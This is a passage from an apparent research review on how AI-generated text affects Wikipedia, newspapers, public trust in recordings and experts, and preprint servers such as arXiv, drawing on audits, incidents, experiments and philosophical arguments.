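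Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the ban and most supported it. Earlier that month, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the ban, warned that an agent can work all day and cause far more disruption than a person using an LLM. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales also opposes letting AI edit directly. In Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026), Wales accepts that newer models hallucinate less but still calls the problem "very, very bad".

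Enforcing the ban still takes a lot of work. 林 explains that even a very high detector score isn't a valid reason for speedy deletion. Someone who removes the chatbot's leftover phrases can avoid speedy deletion, and then a volunteer has to read the sources. Software helps with careless cases. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia has warned users who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata.

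It is hard to tell how well the rules work. 404 Media quotes a complaint that editors were "being overwhelmed" by a growing number of administrative reports about LLMs in the months before the March ban. The first two rules evidently hadn't solved the problem, although new rules also give people more violations to report. Wikipedia's public deletion log includes reasons, so a researcher could count speedy deletions of AI-written articles each month. A fall in that count could mean either fewer AI-written articles or better disguised ones.

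The best evidence that AI use can be reduced comes from Wiki Education's programmes. In autumn 2025, the organisation began checking participants' edits in near real time with the AI detector Pangram and emailing anyone the tool flagged. Of the 6,357 new editors that term, 5% triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the 25% or so that the earlier trend had suggested.

That projection is weaker evidence than a control group would provide, and some students may have learned to disguise AI text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. The drop also began before the November guideline and the March ban, so it is better evidence for training and quick feedback than for either rule.

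### How a false claim can acquire a source

Wikipedia's rule that claims need a published source can fail if the publication got the claim from Wikipedia. With AI text, the loop would run as follows:

1. An editor pastes in an AI-written sentence that is false, perhaps with a citation that doesn't support it.
2. A journalist or author repeats the sentence without saying where it came from, or uses an LLM that does so.
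3. Another editor notices that the sentence needs a better source, finds the new publication and cites it.
4. Anyone who checks the citation now finds that the source supports the sentence, and has no reason to remove it.

Well before LLMs, a Wikipedia article could end up citing a source that had copied the article's own error. In 2008 an American student added a made-up nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the nickname, and the article later cited one of them as evidence for it.

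LLMs could make such loops more common by adding false sentences in step 1 and unchecked repetition in step 2. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was highest among pages on the fringes of the web's link network and lowest among the most central ones. Editors who insist on citing well-known publications therefore have some protection, as long as those publications keep unchecked AI text out of their stories. But well-known publications may never have covered an obscure village or beetle.

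Nobody seems to have documented a complete loop that began with AI text, though AI text has spread within Wikipedia. Wiki Education traced some of Pangram's alerts to AI-written passages that participants had copied into their drafts from existing articles. Science has a similar problem with invented papers that now have their own entries in Google Scholar.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that loops are rare, because a completed loop looks like a properly sourced sentence. Researchers could look for loops by checking the Wikipedia edit histories of articles that detectors have flagged. If a sentence was in the article before its cited source was published, the source may have copied it.

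### Editions with few editors

All these safeguards depend on volunteers who can read the language, and some of Wikipedia's more than 340 language editions have only a few such volunteers. In 2025 the committee that oversees the editions decided to close the Greenlandic one, which had hardly any Greenlandic-speaking editors and had accumulated faulty machine-translated text.

*Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of 51 papers on generating Wikipedia content automatically, found that success depends heavily on whether suitable outside references exist. Languages with few published sources are therefore likely to get the worst automated articles, and they also have the fewest people to correct them. That prediction is an inference from older methods, because the review couldn't cover tools such as ChatGPT.

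Translation is probably the greatest risk for these editions, because an LLM lets someone who doesn't know a language fill that language's Wikipedia with articles. The larger Ukrainian edition adopted a ban much like the English one in May 2026. According to the news site Internetua (2026), the ban allows AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully. An edition with three active editors could adopt the same rule but would struggle to enforce it.

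Brooks and colleagues found lower rates of AI text in the German, French and Italian editions than in English, but those editions have many experienced editors, so the estimates don't show how bad the problem is in smaller ones. Tests of translation software may not reveal it either. Huang and colleagues warn that if LLMs influence the Wikipedia text used in such tests, the models' scores may be inflated.

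### Fewer readers, and perhaps fewer volunteers

People increasingly get Wikipedia's information from chatbots and search summaries without visiting the site. Internetua reports that human traffic has fallen by 8%, which Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales called significant but "not catastrophic". Wikipedia is funded by donations, so it doesn't lose advertising money when readers leave. It may lose future editors, though, since people usually read Wikipedia before they think of correcting it.

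AI summaries caused at least some of the fall. In May 2024 Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Most readers of those two editions live in countries where Google had not yet made the summaries standard. By the end of 2024, the summaries had reduced search visits to the English articles by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

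Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on readers who saw the summaries was probably larger. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

The evidence that losing readers has reduced editing is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles whose content ChatGPT could largely reproduce with articles whose content it could not. Among new and popular articles, those ChatGPT could largely reproduce lost more views and edits after its launch. But *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no change in the number of edits or editors that it could link to ChatGPT.

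In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined English Wikipedia's edit records up to July 2025, focusing on the pages where volunteers discuss articles and set policy. Edits to policy pages and their discussion pages dropped by 22% to 25% relative to article editing when ChatGPT came out, but the longer-term trend didn't change. The comparison can't show whether people also edited articles less, because article editing is its baseline.

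Editing peaked around 2007, and the number of new editors had been falling for years before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the original cause of the shortage. Some of the lost readers, such as those who only wanted to look up a date, may never have become editors anyway. But most of these data were collected too early to show the effect of the recent fall in traffic, and newcomers can take years to become experienced editors. Reeves and colleagues also found that the most active 1% of editors do a growing share of the work on articles and discussion pages. If AI cleanup drives some of them away, Wikipedia could lose much of its capacity to check articles even if the total number of editors hardly changes.

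## Audits and incidents in newsrooms

Newsrooms, which supply many of Wikipedia's sources, face three pressures from AI. Some publish AI-written text, and outsiders send them fabricated articles. AI assistants also answer questions that people used to take to news sites, and they sometimes get the news wrong.

Researchers have used samples of known size to measure AI-generated text in newspapers and errors in AI assistants' answers. The evidence on fabricated submissions comes mainly from individual incidents, which show that a fake can be published but not how often this happens.

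### How much AI text newspapers publish

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 9.1% of them. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that some passages looked AI-written and others human.

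False positives can't explain much of this. In the team's test on 5,029 newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022, Pangram flagged only five. GPTZero, another detector, matched 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels in a test sample but only 78.4% of its "AI" labels, perhaps because the two tools treat mixed text differently. Readers also can't tell from a "mixed" label whether the reporter used AI to write whole paragraphs or to tidy them.

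AI use varied widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst's newspapers. Some of the use was routine and open. For example, Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports from Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them.

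Russell and colleagues read 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two banned it.

The share may have grown since. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 1,000 US news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, and Pangram labelled 18.8% of them AI. The paper collected these articles to test detectors, not to estimate how much news is AI-written, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 9.1%.

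*From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that LLMs rewrote or revised about 2.5% of articles in three Turkish newspapers between 2023 and early 2026. That share is low enough for the detector's mistakes to matter, because a detector that wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written articles would give the same result even if no one had used AI.

### Whether AI-written articles contain more errors

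Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. Newspapers with few editors may both use more AI and catch fewer mistakes, and the team didn't match the articles by newspaper or topic. One outlet in the sample, the *Argonaut*, appeared to consist entirely of AI-written articles under the names of invented reporters.

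Human error matters too. If those rates held for the whole sample, 2.1% of all the articles would be AI-generated with an invented claim, and 4.5% would be human-written with one. AI-generated articles would then account for about a third of the faulty articles in these two groups while making up only about a twentieth of the articles. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five faulty human-written articles and leaves out the mixed ones, which the team didn't check.

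### The summer reading list that nobody checked

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only five exist, according to MediaPost's *Newspapers Run AI-Written Book Section That Lists Nonexistent Titles*. The others included *Tidewater*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that an article about hammocks in the same supplement included journal references that seemed invented or nobody could verify.

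The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia used AI to help produce the list. King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers, distributed it. An executive at the company that owns the *Sun-Times* admitted in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. The company had never reviewed the ones it bought from King Features, because it assumed a newspaper publisher would already have edited them.

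Buscaglia told NPR that the papers "trust that the content they purchase is accurate". An editor could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes, but the *Sun-Times* had left the checking to its supplier. King Features fired Buscaglia (Fortune, 2025), and the owner of the *Sun-Times* said it would start requiring its own editors to review such material.

Hearst's own papers had one of the lowest rates of AI use in the newspaper audit, yet a Hearst company sold this supplement to other publishers. The audit would probably have missed a printed insert even if it had appeared during the study, because Russell and colleagues collected articles from newspapers' web feeds.

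### Outside contributors and fake freelancers

At the largest US papers, AI text appears most often in opinion pieces. In the summer of 2025, the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives, while regular columnists had rates below 0.5%.

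Unlike the real people above, who put their names to text an LLM had helped to write, the freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" may not have existed. In August 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that both outlets had withdrawn features under that name because they were probably AI-generated fiction. The free-expression group Index on Censorship was also withdrawing an article.

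A *Wired* feature about couples who married in online spaces such as Minecraft quoted several people who don't appear to exist. *Wired* admitted that it had not properly fact-checked the story (Tobitt, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*). An editor who had asked for the couples' contact details and tried to reach them would probably have discovered the problem before publication.

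The problem came to light when *Wired* tried to pay for the article. Blanchard couldn't supply the details that the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. According to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*, an editor then ran the story through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human-written. A fraudster who could supply the required payment details might have gone unnoticed for longer.

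At least four publications removed Blanchard's articles, and other editors said they had received pitches. Nobody knows how many other invented freelancers sent pitches that year or how many editors turned them away, so a rate can't be calculated from this case. A publisher could estimate one by checking, in a random sample of its freelance articles, that each author and quoted person exists.

### Seven invented journalists in Iran

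Political campaigns can also use invented authors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how operators in Iran used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and prepare pitches to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026.

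Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the seven. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the seven.

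The total doesn't measure how many editors were fooled, because it includes republished articles and some of Hoskins's posts in a section of the US site Daily Kos where anyone can post without prior staff review. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so it would miss a similar campaign that used another company's model.

The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts. This gives propagandists a reason to target editors, because publication gives an article credibility it would lack on an unknown account.

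How much AI added is less clear. OpenAI noted that the Iranian campaign and a Russian one it exposed at the same time closely resembled influence operations from before AI. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, thinks the Iranians benefited more than the Russians. He told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish their work, which would have been much harder a few years ago.

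### How hard it is to establish that something is AI-made

Fact-checkers often can't determine whether AI produced a false claim. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 articles that the British fact-checker Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, in which AI was a possible factor. Full Fact concluded that AI was definitely involved in 33 cases and almost certainly in another 13. In the remaining 66, or 59%, it used weaker wording or made no judgment about AI.

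A fact-checker can often prove a claim false without knowing how someone made it, so these 66 cases weren't necessarily failures. That uncertainty matters more when the question is whether a recording is genuine. The figures also don't include how long each check took, so they don't show whether AI has increased the average time fact-checkers spend on a claim.

### Errors in AI assistants' answers about the news

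An AI assistant can misreport a news story even when the newsroom has checked every fact in it. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes a test it ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

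AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem. The most common was poor sourcing, found in 31% of answers, where the assistant gave no source, a misleading one or the wrong one. Major factual problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%. An answer could have both kinds of problem.

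Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four answered the same number of questions. The overall figure therefore depends a lot on which assistants the broadcasters tested.

The assessors worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, which may have made them stricter. They also tested 2025 models, which are now well behind the newest ones. The EBU report found improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two tests differed too much to compare directly. Repeating the 2025 test with the same questions would show how much of the problem remains.

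### What AI answers could do to newsroom budgets

Someone who reads an AI assistant's answer instead of the article brings the publisher no advertising revenue and is less likely to subscribe. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* quotes Barbara Massing, the head of the German broadcaster, who warns that without proper attribution, publishers will lose the ability to produce fact-checked journalism. Her statement does not measure lost income.

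In 2025 only 7% of people who read news online got it from AI assistants, though 15% of those under 25 did, according to Reuters Institute figures cited by EBU (2025). AI summaries in search results may affect more readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a 5% fall in English Wikipedia's visits from search by the end of 2024, which gives a rough idea of the scale. A news site that got 40% of its visits from search and lost 5% of those would lose 2% of its total visits.

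The real loss could be larger or smaller. A summary may satisfy someone who only wants a match result, while someone following a court case may still want the full story. Lost revenue reduces checking only if managers cut editors and fact-checkers. Russell and colleagues link heavier AI use at local papers to the papers' limited resources, so a newsroom that loses money could publish more AI text with fewer people to check it.

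### Newsrooms that use AI to check claims

AI can also help reporters examine more evidence than they could by hand. In December 2023, *The New York Times* used an image-recognition tool to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs. The tool picked out more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters reviewed each one, discarded false matches such as shadows and water towers, and measured the rest, identifying 208 craters large enough to have been left by such bombs.

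The reporters didn't need the tool to be right every time, because they checked everything it found before publishing. It could still have missed some craters, so 208 is best read as a minimum.

AI could also help editors screen submissions. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, about as many as Pangram, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written texts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as accurate and cost about three cents per text. Even a small newspaper could afford to check every freelance article with such a model, and doing so might have caught the stories by Margaux Blanchard.

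An editor can't use a detector to verify an author's identity, though. The Iranian operators could have written their articles without AI and still used false names, and an honest freelancer might use an LLM to correct their English. To catch a fake journalist, an editor still has to confirm who the person is and contact the people quoted in the story.

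## Philosophical arguments and experiments on public trust

Readers can rarely check a claim themselves, as an editor can by calling the people quoted in a story. They have to decide whether to believe the newspaper, journal or expert behind it, and AI could make that decision harder even where the checks still work. Philosophers have long asked when it is reasonable to take an expert's word, and some now ask how convincing fakes affect the reasons for doing so. Experiments have tested how people react when they hear about fakes.

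### Why readers have to defer

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that much of what people know rests on evidence that only other people have. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the studies and couldn't assess them. But they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it, which Hardwig considers enough to make the belief rational. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

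Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig adds that most references in a paper are also appeals to authority.

A chain of appeals to other people's evidence has to end with someone who has that evidence. An invented reference breaks the chain because it leads to nobody, while an unsupported citation leads to a real author whose evidence is for a different claim.

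Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's word if they have reason to think the expert is biased or lying. Other experts need to worry less about bad faith because they can detect it by testing a colleague's arguments, but this assumes they have time to do so. If papers arrive faster than reviewers can read them, laypeople have less reason to defer to experts, even though honest experts know as much as before.

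### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. The list predates LLMs, but it helps show which of these kinds of evidence people can fake with AI-generated text.

| Evidence | What an LLM makes easy to fake | What remains hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Fluent explanations and an answer to every objection | Facts that the novice can check personally |
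| Agreement from other experts | Many texts that repeat one view in different words | People who reached the same view by separate routes |
| Ratings and credentials | A claimed degree or a long list of publications | An entry in a university's own records |
| Interests and biases | An author with no visible employer or funder | Funding that outsiders can trace |
| Track records | A list of successes written afterwards | Predictions that others recorded before the outcome |

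Experts' arguments were weak evidence of expertise even in 2001, when Goldman wrote about the problem, because a novice usually can't judge the premises. Goldman thought a novice could still notice that one expert rebutted every point while the other didn't, and could take this as an inconclusive sign of expertise. Quick, smooth answers were a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. An LLM can now write a plausible rebuttal to almost any objection in seconds, so in written debates rebuttals are nearly as easy to fake as quick, smooth answers.

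Credentials, including acceptance by a journal, are only as good as the body that awards them.

Readers can learn a lot about a source's reliability from its interests. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of cancer drug studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But readers need to know who the source is to judge its interests. The Iranian operators who published under invented journalists' names hid theirs from both editors and readers.

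### Why independent agreement and track records hold up better

Goldman uses probability to show when a second opinion adds anything. Call the two experts X and Y. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a novice starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true. One endorsement raises this to 80%. A second endorsement, from an equally good expert who examined the evidence separately, raises it to 94%. If the second person copies the first, the second endorsement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 80% even after a thousand copies.

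Many generated articles repeating one claim should therefore not sway a careful reader. But the reader may not recognise them as copies, because an LLM can word each one differently. Goldman also warns that experts in the same field often share influences, and people who consult the same LLM share an influence too. Wei and colleagues found with their panel of eight AI reviewers that even models from different companies are far from independent.

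Goldman argues that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only an expert can make in advance are easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. The same goes for a mechanic's claim that a particular repair will fix a car.

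Someone could use AI-generated text to fake a good forecasting record. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so if someone published every set, each under a different invented name, one of these forecasters would get every answer right. Readers can guard against this by asking for forecasts on open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and by checking how many other forecasters the same source put forward.

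The larger problem is that novices seldom know an expert's record. A juror can't look one up, and an honest newcomer doesn't have one yet. Goldman's partial solution is that experts with proven records can vouch for the people they train or assess. Journals and universities do much of that vouching, so this evidence mostly reaches the public through institutions that AI-written text may be weakening.

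### What a recording is worth when fakes are easy

People used to have to make fewer of these judgments when they had photographs or videos. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry, meaning roughly how much a video should change what viewers believe. This can happen even if no one is deceived by a deepfake.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will surface. If not, there is a 0.5% chance that someone will release a convincing fake. Someone who sees such a video should think the minister is about 92% likely to be guilty. If better tools raise the chance of a fake to 10%, that figure falls to about 36%. Viewers who doubt the video are then reasoning correctly, even if it is genuine.

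Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) reply in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still be a negligible threat. If the chance of a fake in the bribery example only doubled, from 0.5% to 1%, the video would still make guilt 85% likely. So the disagreement is largely about how common convincing fakes become. Known disputes over deepfakes are still rare, at least in US federal courts.

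Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that people speak more carefully about public events because they know that someone may have recorded the events. Rini thinks this effect matters more than the lies that recordings sometimes expose, as when a White House tape showed in 1974 that President Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere with the Watergate investigation.

The prospect of being recorded does less to discourage lying if anyone can dismiss a recording as fake. Rini expects a series of public disputes over recordings that nobody can settle, after which people will treat a video like testimony, only as reliable as the person who made it. Liars would then have less to fear, even when no deepfake of the event exists. But Rini only suspects that recording technology has made people more honest and offers historical examples instead of measurements, so it is hard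 to say how much honesty is at risk.

### Whether social rules made recordings reliable

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that cameras alone never provided this reliability. People could trust news photographs because photographers and editors followed rules against faking and punished those who broke them. On this view, deepfakes are further violations of rules that some people have always broken. They make recordings somewhat less reliable but don't change what kind of evidence a recording is.

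In 1869, after a trial over fake photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph any more. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, a short-lived revolutionary government. He had made them by pasting its members' heads onto photographs of actors. American newspapers routinely altered pictures in the late nineteenth century. Faking became less common as news photographers built a professional identity around accuracy, even though the technology for faking never went away.

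In the bribery example, such rules can offset better fakes. If the chance of a convincing fake is 10%, but a newspaper rejects 95% of fakes and publishes every genuine video, the chance of a fake appearing there is back to 0.5%. A video published there again makes guilt 92% likely.

This is a good reason to doubt that trust in recordings must collapse, but there is still reason for concern. Some American papers were still printing composite pictures in the 1920s, so the change took decades. The rules also constrain professionals much more than anonymous accounts. And the newspaper in the example can reject 95% of fakes only if it still has staff who can recognise them.

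### When politicians call true stories fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend". They expect false denials to become more believable as the public learns how realistic deepfakes are, according to the Brennan Center, a US policy institute.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read made-up responses attributed to the politicians. In some responses, the politicians said nobody could know what was true any more, and in others they tried to rally supporters against their opponents.

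Politicians who falsely called a damaging story fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and the tactic worked on voters of different parties. It mostly failed when the evidence was a video, and it didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media. *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Williamson's summary of the research, reports that fact-checking can also eliminate the benefit.

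These results fit Fallis's account, since denials worked better against written reports, which have always been easier to make up than videos. They also suggest that videos still held liars in check when the researchers ran the experiments. But the paper first appeared in 2024, before today's video generators, so video may now offer less protection. The lack of an effect on trust in the media is only weak evidence against Rini, because one made-up denial in a survey can't reproduce the long series of disputes that Rini predicts will do the damage.

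### What a picture quiz did to newspaper readers

Warnings about AI fakes could make people give up on the news or turn to outlets they consider reliable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested this with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. According to the trial's registration, Campante's *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), some readers saw three pairs of pictures and guessed which picture in each pair was AI-generated. A control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and answered questions unrelated to AI.

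The quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1. The drop in trust is small. If trust follows a bell curve, it would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

Yet the same readers' daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately after the quiz. Five months later, 1.1% more of them had kept their subscriptions than in the control group, which cut cancellations by about a third. This implies that roughly 3 in 100 subscribers in the control group had cancelled, compared with 2 in 100 of those who took the quiz.

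Campante and colleagues explain this by the relative value of a trustworthy source. Suppose a reader believes that 98% of the newspaper's pictures and 90% of those on social media are genuine. After the quiz, the reader lowers these estimates to 95% and 60%. The reader now trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 8 percentage points to 35.

This is encouraging for Habgood-Coote's view, because readers relied more on an institution with rules against faking once they doubted their own ability to spot fakes. It also gives newspapers a financial reason to keep checking. However, one of the researchers works for the newspaper, which benefits from the finding. The participants were already its readers, and people without an outlet they trust may respond to the same quiz by avoiding news altogether. In autumn 2025, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact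 on News Consumption* tested whether similar information has the same effect on a larger scale, in a trial with about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet.

### Labels and opinion surveys

Labelling news articles as AI-generated can also lower trust. Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans real AI-generated news articles, some of them labelled as such. On average, people considered labelled news less trustworthy, even though they judged the articles just as accurate and fair. The drop was mostly among people who already trusted the news more, and it largely disappeared when the articles listed their sources.

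Such distrust can be reasonable even if the article is accurate. Russell and colleagues found invented claims far more often in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones, and a reader who can't check an article should take that difference into account. A list of sources gives the reader something to check, though the experiment didn't test whether people can tell a good list from an invented one.

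Opinion surveys show no sudden loss of trust since ChatGPT's release. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 76% in October 2024, but most of that drop happened by the end of 2021. In the Digital News Report, a yearly survey covering dozens of countries, overall trust in news was 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Opposite changes in different groups could still cancel out in the average, and AI's effects may take longer to appear.

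### Justified distrust and indiscriminate doubt

A fall in trust isn't always harmful. If a journal starts to accept more bad papers, its readers should trust it less. Doubt becomes indiscriminate when people lower their trust in reliable and unreliable sources alike. The extreme case is what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism, the view that no source of knowledge can be trusted.

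Indiscriminate doubt does the most damage when most of what people see is true. Suppose 95 of every 100 stories a person sees are true, and the person believes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, the person will believe one fewer false story and 19 fewer true ones. This matters because, as *Echoes of Doubt* notes, people encounter misinformation online less often than many assume.

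It was sensible for the German readers to lose confidence in their own eye, since *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so. Their lower trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is harder to justify, because the quiz gave them no evidence that the newspaper had become less accurate. Their behaviour was more discerning than their survey answers, since they went back to the newspaper more often. In the American experiments, the politicians' false denials cast doubt on true stories.

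None of these experiments shows whether warnings about AI make people better at telling true stories from false ones. A researcher could give some people the picture quiz, then show everyone true and false stories from well-known and unknown outlets, along with a politician's false denial of one of the true stories. If Chesney and Citron are right, the people who took the quiz would be more likely to believe the denial, even if they also became better at rejecting false stories.

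## How limits, bans and disclosure rules have worked in science publishing

Preprint servers, conferences and journals have tried to protect the people who check papers by changing the rules for authors. Some limit who can submit or how many papers one person can submit. Others punish authors who leave unchecked AI text in a paper, and many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. Most of the limits are less than a year old, so there has been little time to find out whether they work.

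arXiv has introduced four new rules since October 2025. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of its volunteer moderators at about 300, so September's submissions came to about 135 for each of them. Another server, OSF Preprints, stopped taking submissions altogether in August 2025.

### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Review articles survey existing research, and position papers argue for a view. An LLM can produce either without running an experiment. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many of the review articles it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

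The Decoder reports that arXiv lacks the resources for in-depth quality checks and now relies on outside peer review as a filter. This saves moderators time but shifts the first reading to journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of time. It also delays good surveys by months, and a position paper on a current dispute may be out of date by the time a journal accepts it. Stanford authors can instead post such papers immediately in the Stanford Digital Repository, but authors elsewhere may have no equivalent.

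arXiv doesn't seem to have published how many surveys it has turned away. Its total submissions have kept rising, but that says little about this rule, which doesn't cover ordinary research papers.

### Endorsement for new authors

Until January 2026 an academic email address was enough to start posting on arXiv. First-time authors now generally need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

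Some evidence supports this, since Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose last authors had published little. But inexperience is a poor guide to any one person's work, and the rule also keeps out honest newcomers who don't know anyone in the field. A doctoral student in a large department can ask a supervisor, but an independent researcher, or someone at a university where nobody posts on arXiv, may have to write to strangers. The new rule favours people with contacts, whereas under the old one an email address from a poor university counted much the same as one from a rich university.

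According to *Math Endorsement*, authors in mathematics can get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. This helps students who publish with their supervisors more than it helps people who work alone.

Endorsers also do some of the screening. arXiv asks them to confirm that a paper suits the field, not that it is correct. Monperrus, a software researcher, still asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review, because reading every paper closely takes too long.

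The endorsement rule hasn't prevented a large increase in the number of people writing papers for arXiv. That increase caused most of the growth that Contaldi found in mathematics. Many of them may have posted before or joined as co-authors, so they wouldn't have needed an endorsement.

### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

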